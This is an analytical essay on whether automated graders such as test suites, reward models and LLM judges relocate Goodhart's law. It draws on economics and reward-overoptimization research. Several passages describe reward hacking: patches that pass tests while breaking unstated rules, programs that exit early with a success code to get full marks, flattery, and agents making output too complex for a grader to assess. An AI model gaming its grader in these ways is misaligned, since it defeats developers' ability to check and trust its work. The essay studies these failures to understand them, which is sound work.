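# Whether automated evaluators relocate Goodhart's law to the grader

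## Goodhart's law and the argument that it moves to the grader

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide to what it measures once people optimize for it. Economists encountered the problem in monetary policy, and teachers know it as teaching to the test. It matters for AI because developers now train and select AI systems with automated evaluators, such as test suites, models that predict human preferences, and language models that act as judges. These evaluators reduce the effort of checking work, so people can delegate more of it to AI. Critics object that a system optimized against an automated evaluator learns to score well on it, and that Goodhart's law then applies to the evaluator.

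Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) to fix a bug that makes an online shop's refunds a few cents wrong. The agent's patch passes all the tests, and she accepts it without reading it closely. But the patch pays refunds as store credit, when they should go back to the card the customer paid with. The tests miss this because they only compare amounts, and nobody wrote the rule down because everyone at the shop knows it. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes how a patch can follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, and still break a rule that appears nowhere in the repository.

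The *target* is what the programmer wants, which is refunds that are correct under the shop's own rules. The *proxy* is the number of passing tests, which she measures in place of the target. The *grader* is the test suite, or more generally any automated evaluator used to select or train a system. The *policy* is the model that wrote the patch, viewed as a distribution over outputs, since a hundred requests for the same fix would produce a range of patches, some more likely than others. *Optimization pressure* is how hard someone selects or trains for high grades. An agent that retries until the tests pass applies a little, and a developer who trains a model on millions of test results applies much more. A *false positive* is a bad output that the grader accepts, such as the store-credit patch.

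In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the research organisation METR had four open-source maintainers review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real bug reports. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. This figure accounts for their strictness, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that their projects had already merged. Some of the rejected patches were merely untidy, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the bug. METR does not treat the result as a limit on what such agents can do, because the agents had one attempt each and no feedback, and the newest model dated from 2025.

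### Why cheap grading widens delegation

The programmer skipped the close reading because it would have eaten up the time that the agent saved her. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) writes this choice as a sum. Doing the work by hand costs C_w. Delegating costs C_a for using the AI, plus C_v(s) for checking with effort s, plus C_w again whenever the AI is wrong (probability 1 − p_a) and the check catches it (probability φ(s)). On cost alone, delegation pays when

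C_a + C_v(s) + (1 − p_a) · φ(s) · C_w < C_w.

Suppose the fix takes an hour by hand and five minutes to request, the AI gets it right 70% of the time, and the check catches every error. The worker redoes the failures by hand, which adds an average of 18 minutes. If checking takes 50 minutes of reading, delegation takes 5 + 50 + 18 = 73 minutes, so she should do the work herself. With a one-minute test run instead, delegation takes 24 minutes. In the paper's model, a small change in the worker's or the AI's ability can abruptly move the worker from not delegating to delegating with checks, or to delegating without them. A test suite that catches only half the errors reduces the total further, to 15 minutes, because the worker doesn't redo the mistakes it misses, but those mistakes lower the quality of the work.

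Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, see the same force in the market. The first AI products to spread widely were chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds. They expect human capacity to check work to become the main limit on growth. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies this idea to design and recommends dividing a task until the delegator can verify each part.

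How easily a task can be checked also affects what developers can train a system to do. The AI researcher Jason Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Much of the work of checking can be done in advance, because once somebody has written good test cases, every later solution takes seconds to check. Wei's conditions for an easily trainable task include agreement on what counts as a good solution, speed, and "low noise", meaning that the check tracks the quality of the solution as tightly as possible. The objection to automated graders is about this last condition.

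### Best-of-n and KL divergence

The simplest way to optimize against a grader is *best-of-n*, which means drawing n outputs from the policy, grading them all and keeping the highest-graded one. The policy itself does not change, and a larger n means more optimization pressure.

Training does change the model, so counting samples no longer works, and researchers often use *KL divergence* to measure how far the optimized policy has moved from the one it started as. For each output of the new policy, take the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of that ratio, in units called nats:

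KL = average over new outputs y of ln( π_new(y) / π_old(y) ).

An unchanged policy has a KL divergence of zero from the original. If a policy now always gives an answer it used to give once in a thousand tries, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. For best-of-n sampling, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 0.2 nats for two samples, 6 for a thousand and 10 for sixty thousand.

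They also warn against using KL divergence to compare optimization methods. Reinforcement learning, which trains the policy to make highly graded outputs more likely, reaches a much higher KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. A policy can drift a long way in directions unrelated to the grade, and a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a lot.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

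Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the reformulation to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern. ("Target" in that sentence means the number people aim at, which in the refund example is the proxy.)

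Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, building on Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017).

- *Regressional*: selecting for the proxy also selects for the proxy's error. Among many similar patches, the one at the top of the ranking probably owes part of its lead to a lucky run of an unreliable test.
- *Extremal*: at very high grades, the proxy and the target no longer relate as they did in ordinary cases. A grader that learned from answers of normal length that longer is better goes on rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.
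- *Causal*: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not pass through the target. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer adds length and no information.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with goals of its own, works on the proxy. A company that knows its customers choose models by a public benchmark trains its model on the benchmark's questions.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of these, and a little algebra shows why. Let the grade M equal the true quality G plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. The expected quality of an output with grade m is then

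E[G | M = m] = E[G] + (m − E[M]) · Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise)).

If quality and noise vary equally, half of every gain in the grade is a real gain in quality. Harder selection therefore keeps improving quality, but by less than it raises the grade. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this gap occurs with every inexact metric. *Goodhart Taxonomy* adds that someone who faces only this variant of Goodhart's law should still pick the option with the highest grade.

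Extremal Goodhart can make things worse in absolute terms. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. In Garrabrant's example, height correlates with basketball ability over the normal range, but the tallest person on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk.

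The strength of Goodhart's law also depends on how the grader's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, find only a very weak form of the law when errors are normally distributed. When huge errors are common enough (the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has), grade and quality correlate negatively among the top-graded outputs, because an extremely high grade is then mostly the result of a huge error. Majka and El-Mhamdi build a case in which large errors also tend to fall on bad outputs. Expected quality then falls towards zero as the required grade m rises, in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where b describes the tail of the errors. With b = 3, doubling the required grade cuts expected quality to a quarter. Test suites can have errors of this sort. For example, a program that quits early with a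 success code may get full marks for doing nothing.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be useful and that its regressional variant does not feel like something the original law was about. The second objection matters for graders because, if ordinary noise is enough to count as Goodhart's law, the law holds for every imperfect grader, and a developer learns very little about the damage from knowing that it holds.

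### The premises of the argument

Applied to automated graders, the law gives an argument with three premises.

1. Every automated grader is an imperfect proxy for the target.
2. Optimization finds the grader's errors and amplifies them.
3. A better grader has fewer errors, but stronger optimization finds those too.

The argument concludes that a better grader moves the failure without removing it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) defend a general version in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that a grader compresses many qualities into one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated one can score the same. Training then pushes the policy towards such blind spots, and when the grader and policy adapt to each other, they may settle on the blind spots they share. They say that replacing human raters with an AI judge "shifts the proxy gap", because the policy is now trained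 towards one model's approximation of what people value. They apply the argument to unit tests and mathematics checkers too, which they regard as objective but narrow.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026) supports the premise that every grader is imperfect, claiming that all verifiers, learned or rule-based, have some error that cannot be eliminated. For some verifiers, the error is large. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined performance fixes that coding agents wrote and projects merged. Of the 28 fixes that came with tests, 17 had tests that also passed on the unfixed code, so those tests could not detect whether the fix had been made.

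A grader would be a counterexample if its verdicts matched the target on every output the policy could produce. A proof checker comes close, if the formal statement is what the person wanted proved. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) ran best-of-n against two graders. With a learned verifier, true performance peaked near n = 512 and dropped to 0.10 at n = 2,048. With a verifier that executes the solution, it rose steadily to 0.83. The paper assumes that its execution verifier is sound, so the result is evidence about what a perfect grader would do. It doesn't show how many tasks have such a grader, and the refund code task is one that doesn't.

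In *Odds Law* (2026), a grader's acceptance multiplies the odds that an output is correct by β/α, where β is the probability that the grader accepts a correct output and α is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If β is 90% and α is 10%, the factor is nine, which raises even odds to a 90% chance. But the 10% applies to ordinary mistakes. If optimization leads the policy to produce wrong outputs that the grader accepts 90% of the time, the factor falls to one and a pass gives no evidence that the output is correct, even though the grader hasn't changed. A false-positive rate that stayed flat as optimization pressure grew would be evidence against the premise that optimization finds the grader's errors. The rate could stay flat because the errors are too hard to reach or because real solutions are easier to find than fakes.

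The third premise is that stronger optimization cancels the gains from better graders. Evidence from *Done, But Still Working* (2026) suggests that better graders do help. Across 893 runs of one coding model, patches that had passed some other test in the repository passed the hidden tests 60% of the time, against 72% for patches that had passed the test file or module the hidden tests came from. The tests were not assigned at random, so their quality may not explain the whole difference, and 28% of the latter group still failed the hidden tests. *Grounded Scaling* states the condition for real progress as lowering the verifier's error faster than the model overfits to it. Catalini and colleagues doubt that AI checkers will manage this unaided, since a checker that shares failure modes with the system it checks can make more work look verified while errors accumulate. Evidence against the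 premise would be a succession of graders, each under at least as much optimization pressure as the one before, with a steadily shrinking gap between grade and target.

The word "moves" is also ambiguous. It could mean that some failure remains, which follows almost directly from the grader's imperfection. It could also mean that as much failure remains as before, which is a far stronger claim and depends on optimization outpacing the grader.

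### Shortfall, reversal and displacement

The argument may predict any of three outcomes, and telling them apart requires a second measurement. Experimenters use a *gold reward*, a stronger measure that stands in for the target and that nobody optimizes. For code, this might be a maintainer's review or *held-out tests*, which the optimized system never sees. According to Garrabrant, this works because one can optimize with one proxy and get an accurate estimate from a second if their errors are independent.

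*Shortfall* means that the target improves, but by less than the grade does. As optimization pressure increases, the grade and the gold reward both rise, and the gap between them widens. Regressional Goodhart predicts this. A person who trusts the grade will be too optimistic, but will still be better off for having optimized.

*Reversal* means that the target gets worse while the grade keeps rising. Gao and colleagues measured this for models of human preference, where the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measure the drop as the best true reward at any level of pressure minus the true reward at full pressure. They found a drop in 19.3% of experiments in small simulated environments, so an imperfect proxy does not guarantee a reversal. Their geometric account explains why a drop is less likely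 when the proxy is close to the target. Stopping early helps against reversal, but under pure shortfall it only gives up gains.

*Displacement* means that once someone fixes one flaw in the grading, optimization exploits another. Observing it takes two rounds of optimization, one before the fix and one after. Suppose the programmer adds a test that refunds go to the original card, and the next patch passes it but skips the fraud check. The old exploit is gone, but the gap has reopened elsewhere. The opposite finding would be a gap that stays closed after the repair, under equal or greater optimization pressure, as measured by a gold reward that does not share the repaired grader's blind spots. A gold reward that shares them would miss the new exploit. Repairs can still help when displacement occurs. The programmer could uncover a new flaw after every fix and still end up with better refund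 code each time, if each flaw does less harm than the one before.

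## Why partial measurement distorts effort

The tests for the refund fix covered the amounts but not where the money went. Economists studied the same situation in human jobs decades before coding agents existed. They call the person who delegates work the *principal* and the one who does it the *agent*. They ask how the principal should pay the agent when she can measure only part of the job. Because effort is limited, they argue, rewarding the measured part can draw effort away from the rest. This gives the argument against automated graders a mechanism.

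### Paying for test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with a dispute over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters thought the incentive would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought a fixed salary would be better, because teachers paid by test scores would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the basic skills that the test measured.

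In the model, a teacher divides her time between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. She enjoys teaching up to a point, so she does some of both for a fixed salary. A bonus for test scores leads her to spend more time on basic skills. If the two activities compete for her energy, each hour on thinking skills now costs her more, and she cuts back on them. Let C_12 be the amount by which an extra hour on basics raises that cost, and C_22 the amount by which an extra hour on thinking raises it. Each extra hour on basics then displaces C_12/C_22 hours on thinking. If the test measures basic skills without error, the best bonus per hour is

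s = B_1 − B_2 · C_12 / C_22,

where B_1 and B_2 are what an extra hour on basics and on thinking is worth to the school. Suppose both are worth $50 and each hour on basics displaces 0.6 hours on thinking. The best bonus is then $20, whereas a school that ignored the displacement would pay $50. A noisy test lowers the bonus further, because the teacher's pay then depends partly on luck.

C_12 can also be negative. Drilling the basics might make it easier to teach students to reason, and in that case the school should pay more than $50, since the bonus also increases the teaching that nobody measures. Partial measurement therefore pulls effort away from unmeasured work when the tasks are substitutes for the agent, but it can increase that effort when they are complements.

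In Holmstrom and Milgrom's most extreme case, a homeowner hires a contractor. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much care he takes, and careless work is worthless to her. Speed and care draw on the same limited attention. Even the smallest bonus for punctuality moves all of his attention to speed, so the best contract has no bonus. This holds even if he doesn't mind risk, but only if he would do some careful work for a fixed fee.

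They find a similar pattern in fast food. Franchise owners kept at least 90% of their sales, while managers of otherwise similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives on sales or profit. A manager with a large sales bonus could run down the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure and belongs to someone else. Prendergast (1999) cites other empirical work in which people shift their effort in response to partial incentives, and concludes that complex jobs will typically lack explicit pay for performance.

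Besides weaker incentives, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend restricting what agents may do when their performance is hard to measure, and splitting jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives while another does the rest. A software company could similarly optimize a coding agent hard on work that its tests cover well, and delegate less of the other work to it. But some jobs can't be split this way, because a worker can always trade quality for speed. The refund fix is one of these, since a single patch determines both the amount of the refund and where it goes.

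### Measures that reward manipulation

George Baker's 1992 paper *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* addresses a related problem, in which a measure rewards the wrong things. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2018), gives a small example in which the principal values only real work, e_1, but her measure is e_1 + e_2, where e_2 is manipulation. Paying based on this measure wastes effort even though the measure contains no random error.

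Suppose each kind of effort costs the worker half its square. If she earns s for each unit of measured output, she chooses e_1 = e_2 = s. The real work is worth s and the two kinds of effort together cost s², which leaves a net gain of s − s². This gain is largest, at 0.25, when s = 0.5. At s = 1, where the bonus equals the full value of real work, the waste cancels the whole gain. A moderate incentive is therefore better than a strong one or none.

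Holmström's real-world example is the American bank Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling extra products to existing customers. The practice was profitable for years, but after the bank tightened its sales goals, some managers opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million, and it paid $185 million in penalties.

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two properties, its distortion and its risk. Risk matters in employment because people dislike pay that depends on luck. A developer doesn't have to compensate a model for an uncertain reward, so distortion carries over most directly to graders. Holmstrom and Milgrom say their analysis doesn't depend on risk aversion either.

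### Wang and Huang's model

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who in 2020 used principal-agent theory to study AI rewards that leave out part of what people want. Wang and Huang go further and claim to prove that reward hacking follows from any finite evaluation system.

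They describe an output by N separate qualities, or dimensions, such as accuracy, brevity and security. The grader covers K of them, and K is smaller than N. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, for example computation, to divide among the dimensions. More effort on a dimension improves it, with diminishing returns. The principal gives dimension i a weight w_i, and the grader gives each dimension that it covers a weight r_i. The agent then behaves as if its own weights were

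- λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i on a graded dimension
- (1 − λ)·w_i on an ungraded dimension.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the grade, rather than what the principal wants, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang suggest estimating it by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. They claim only that these weights describe the system's behaviour, not that the system calculates with them.

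Their first result is that the agent puts too little effort into the ungraded dimensions. Divide each of the agent's weights by the principal's. The ratio is 1 − λ on an ungraded dimension and 1 − λ + λ·r_i/w_i on a graded one, which is always larger. The agent allocates effort so that the last unit brings the same weighted return on every dimension. Suppose an ungraded dimension received more effort than in the principal's ideal allocation. Because its ratio is the lowest, every other dimension would also have to receive more than its ideal share, and the total would exceed the budget. The ungraded dimensions must therefore receive less than their ideal share, provided that every dimension receives some effort. Only one allocation is ideal, so the agent's allocation is worth less to the principal.

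Wang and Huang call the ratio a *distortion index* and propose computing it before deployment to forecast what a system will overdo. If human raters reward pleasant answers more than the principal would, the index for user satisfaction is high, and the model predicts flattery. Only the comparison between dimensions is informative, because a dimension with an index of 1.1 will lose effort if another has an index of 9, yet Wang and Huang take any index above 1 as the sign of too much effort. They report no experiment that tests such forecasts, and flattery and padded answers were well known before the model predicted them.

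### An example with two dimensions

Suppose an output has two equally valued dimensions (w = 1 for both), quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort budget is 1. The ideal is to spend half on each, for a total value of 2 × √0.5, or about 1.41. With square roots, the agent divides its effort in proportion to the squares of its weights. If the grader covers only the first dimension, with r = 1, and λ is 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5. It spends 80% of its effort on the first dimension and 20% on the second, for a total value of √0.8 + √0.2, or about 1.34, which is 5% below the ideal.

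| What the grader covers | λ | Effort on first / second dimension | Loss against the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First dimension only | 0.5 | 80% / 20% | 5% |
| First dimension only | 0.9 | 99% / 1% | 23% |
| First dimension, and the second at half weight | 0.9 | 77% / 23% | 4% |

When the grade drives nearly all of the agent's behaviour, the ungraded dimension gets almost no effort. Adding a second grade for that dimension, even at half the correct weight, recovers more than four fifths of the loss. In this example at least, improving the grader mostly reduces the failure rather than moving it elsewhere. The improvement depends on the weights, however. If the second grade counts ten times as much as the first, the loss rises back to 22%, because the agent now neglects the first dimension.

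These losses are modest partly because one good dimension can make up for a bad one. But refunding the right amount doesn't make up for sending it to the wrong place. If the output's value were the product of the two qualities, the 99-to-1 split would lose 80% of that value.

### What the loss is measured against

Wang and Huang compare the graded agent with an ideal, not with an agent that had no grader or a worse one. Their equations do include an agent that the grader doesn't influence (the case λ = 0), but that agent already achieves the ideal. They assume a system whose objective matches the principal's exactly until it is graded. They also fix its budget, so grading can't make it work harder or teach it anything. Under these assumptions, a grader that leaves something out can only do harm.

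The two-dimension example describes training poorly. If λ stands for optimization pressure, the target in the example falls from the start, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it first rises. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model can allow for such a rise because a bonus in that model increases total effort as well as redirecting it.

Suppose that in the example, training against the grader also makes the agent more capable, which amounts to a larger budget. At λ = 0.9 with only the first dimension graded, a budget two thirds larger brings the total value back to 1.41. At λ = 0.5, an increase of 11% is enough. The second dimension is still worse than it was, which may be unacceptable if that dimension is security. But whether a partial grader leaves the principal better off depends on how much capability the training adds, which the theorem doesn't cover.

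Wang and Huang also concede that the distortion shrinks when dimensions are correlated, since effort spent on reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Such dimensions are complements, in the sense used in the teaching example. A coding agent that reads the shop's payment code to get the amounts right may also come across the rule about the original card.

### Coverage as tools multiply

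Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents that use tools, such as a search engine, a database and a payment system. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, because the agent can use it well or badly. Each pair of tools that interact adds another, because the agent can pass the output of one to the other correctly or incorrectly. With T tools, the number of dimensions is therefore at least

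N = T + a · T(T − 1)/2,

where a is the share of pairs that interact. They also assume that grading a dimension costs at least some fixed amount of engineering work. If spending on graders grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions that the graders cover falls towards zero. For example, suppose that every pair interacts and that developers can afford to grade two dimensions per tool. With ten tools they cover 20 of 55 dimensions, or 36%. With a hundred tools they cover 200 of 5,050, or 4%.

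The arithmetic is sound, but Wang and Huang conclude that distortion must grow as coverage falls, citing their first result, which shows only that some loss exists whenever coverage is incomplete. The square-root example, extended to many equally valued dimensions with λ = 0.9 and r = 1, contradicts their conclusion. The loss is 23% when the grader covers half of the dimensions and 42% when it covers a tenth, but it falls to 23% at one hundredth and 4% at one thousandth. It falls because a few graded dimensions among thousands can't absorb much of the effort before their returns diminish.

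The conclusion does hold in the example if developers put more weight on the few dimensions they can grade. If the total weight of the grade always equals the total value of all the dimensions, the loss at one-hundredth coverage is 89%. This weighting is probably closer to how developers train a coding agent whose only reward is passing tests. Experiments with such agents find that the gap between visible and held-out tests widens as programs grow. This fits the prediction but doesn't establish that pairs of components are the cause.

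Testing how tools interact may also take less work than assumed. A single test that places an order, refunds it and checks the customer's card covers the order database, the payment system and the link between them. Nobody has to write a separate test for each pair of tools if checking the final outcome reveals when any pair has failed.

### Whether one score covers one dimension

Wang and Huang anticipate this objection. They reply that an evaluator that gives a whole task a single score provides the agent with only one dimension of feedback, however sophisticated the evaluator is. By their count, K is then 1 and coverage is as low as it can be.

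Their own equations, however, imply that a single number can be enough. Suppose the score adds up all N dimensions with the principal's weights, so that r_i = w_i throughout. The agent's weight on each dimension is then λ·w_i + (1 − λ)·w_i = w_i, so the agent chooses the ideal allocation whatever the value of λ. This works because what the principal wants in this model is itself a single number, the weighted sum of the qualities.

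This also limits Wang, Tian and colleagues' argument from compression. Reducing many qualities to one number does no harm by itself, since a correct score would give the same number only to outputs that the principal values equally. Harm comes from a score that omits a quality or weights it wrongly, as in Holmström's example of manipulation. Real scores often have this defect, for example when a rubric omits criteria. But the size of the defect varies, and people can measure and reduce it, whereas counting dimensions makes every single-score grader look equally bad.

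### Agents that degrade the grader

The discussion so far assumes that the agent's actions don't change the grader. Wang and Huang call this the "Goodhart regime" and contrast it with a "Campbell regime", in which the agent spends part of its effort on making the grader less effective. A coding agent could do this without tampering with the grader's code, by submitting a patch so long and intricate that the grader can no longer assess it accurately.

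One conjecture is that agents start making their output hard to assess once their capability passes some threshold. A weak agent gains most from real work. As its capability grows, the returns to real work diminish until it gains more by making assessment harder. Just above the threshold, a more capable agent could leave the principal worse off than a less capable one would.

Wang and Huang say they haven't proved this. The argument depends on a mathematical condition that they haven't verified in general, and on the assumption, which they call plausible but not undeniable, that a grader's effective coverage never increases as the agent becomes more capable. That assumption is reasonable for a fixed grader facing ever more complex outputs, but much less so if developers improve the grader along with the agent. Developers can also limit the complexity, for instance by rejecting any patch that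 is too long to check. Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to restrict what agents may do when their performance is hard to measure would support such a rule.

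## Reward models under heavy optimization

Wang and Huang's model compares a graded agent with an ideal one, so it can't show how the target changes as optimization pressure builds up. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 for *reward models*, which developers use when no test can decide whether an answer is good. A reward model is a language model modified to output a single score. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains the model so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer they prefer:

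P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then selects or trains a policy for high scores.

### A reward model in place of human raters

Collecting human ratings at every level of optimization pressure would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized GPT-3-era policies against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

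The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. One of Gao and colleagues' prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The proxy picked "A sponge" out of ten answers, one about a tornado out of a hundred, and one about a pothole out of 30,000. The tornado answer had a much higher proxy score than the sponge and a lower gold score. The gold model rated the pothole slightly above the sponge, at 0.55 against 0.48, so the gold reward is an imperfect proxy too. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

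### The two fitted laws

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The curves that fitted best were

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n
- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α and β are constants that depend on the grader and the optimization method. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial gain in gold reward per unit of d, and β sets how fast that gain shrinks as the policy moves away from its starting point. The loss grows with d² while the gain grows with d, so the loss eventually exceeds the gain. The loss grows more slowly in the reinforcement learning law, because log d grows more slowly than d, but the gold reward still peaks and then falls without limit. The second formula can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

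Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. That successful prediction is better evidence for the formula than a curve fitted after the fact. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

### What a better grader gains

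The best-of-n law peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold reward is α²/(4β). If α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples to reach. The gold reward there is 1. The last column of the table shows a better grader with the same α and half the β.

| d | KL divergence | Samples needed | Gold reward, β = 0.25 | Gold reward, β = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
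| 1 | 1 nat | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 4 nats | 150 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 9 nats | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 4 | 16 nats | 24 million | 0 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 25 nats | 200 billion | −1.25 | 1.88 |

Halving β doubles the attainable peak and moves it from 4 nats to 16. Optimizing against the better grader also yields a higher gold reward at every level of pressure in the table. The gold reward still falls after the peak, but a developer using best-of-n would have to draw about 24 million answers to a prompt to reach that point.

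Under the reinforcement learning law, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so its position is even more sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from about 7 nats to 20 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79.

These laws therefore partly support the claim that a better grader only moves the failure, since any β above zero eventually brings a reversal. But the better grader produces a real gain before then, and a developer who stops optimizing near the peak keeps that gain.

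### Why noise alone doesn't cause a reversal

Regressional Goodhart can't explain the reversal in this curve. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, harder selection always raises the expected gold reward, though by less than it raises the grade. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds for any noise confined to a narrow enough range.

They use this to interpret the constants. The proxy's score grows roughly in proportion to d, and the amount by which α falls below the proxy's slope can be read as the regressional loss. They attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, as optimized answers become unlike those the proxy learned from. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's analysis showed that thick-tailed noise could also make the gold reward fall, so the curves don't prove this explanation.

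Gao and colleagues also thought their policies were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately. They warned that the laws may break down for systems that can, which makes it risky to apply the fitted numbers to current models.

### Grader size, policy size and the KL penalty

Larger proxy reward models did better. β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, and each tenfold increase in size reduced it by roughly the same amount. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, so almost all of the benefit came from the lower β.

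More preference data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, and beyond that they all improved. Using four times as much data substantially improved the gold reward, but training four times on the same data made no difference.

Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found no sign that the larger one exploited a given grader sooner, although the premise that stronger optimization finds more of a grader's errors suggests that it should. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

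A common safeguard is the *KL penalty*, which subtracts more from the reward the further the policy drifts from its starting point. In these experiments, it acted like early stopping. The policy settled at a lower KL divergence, but its gold reward was no higher than that of an unpenalized policy at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

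Stopping early works only if the developer knows when the gold reward peaks. The developer can't tell this from the grade, which is still rising when the gold reward starts to fall. Someone has to check the outputs by another measure during training or predict the peak from earlier runs. The developer could also retrain the reward model along the way, which the fitted law predicts would raise the final gold reward.

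### Methods without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Because there is no separate grader to exploit, one might expect the reversal to disappear.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. They trained models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with reference summaries from the dataset. As the models' KL divergence from the starting model grew, their win rate rose and then fell. Models that were allowed to drift far did best after seeing only a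 quarter of the training data. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fitted about equally well. Their best-of-n formula has the same quadratic shape.

In DPO, the policy is also the grader. Its implicit score for an answer depends on how much more probable training has made that answer, and the comparisons constrain only the differences in score between answers in the data. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three possible answers, where one comparison favours the first answer over the second and another favours the reverse. If all three answers start out equally likely, any policy that keeps the first two equally probable satisfies the training objective. That includes a policy that gives each of them half the time, but also one that almost always gives the third answer, which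 nobody has rated. In a small simulated task, all three methods tested shifted substantial probability onto sequences outside the data.

Larger models were less prone to reversal, and the largest showed little or none when trained with IPO. Gao and colleagues saw no such benefit from larger policies, but they kept the grader the same size. In DPO a larger policy is also a larger grader, so the two results are compatible.

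Rafailov and colleagues also added a length correction to address a known flaw, DPO's tendency to produce longer and longer answers. The reversal remained and may have become worse. This is consistent with displacement, although they didn't identify which new flaw the policy was exploiting.

### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score badly with the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a version of Gao and colleagues' set-up. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they made a quarter of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human raters. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

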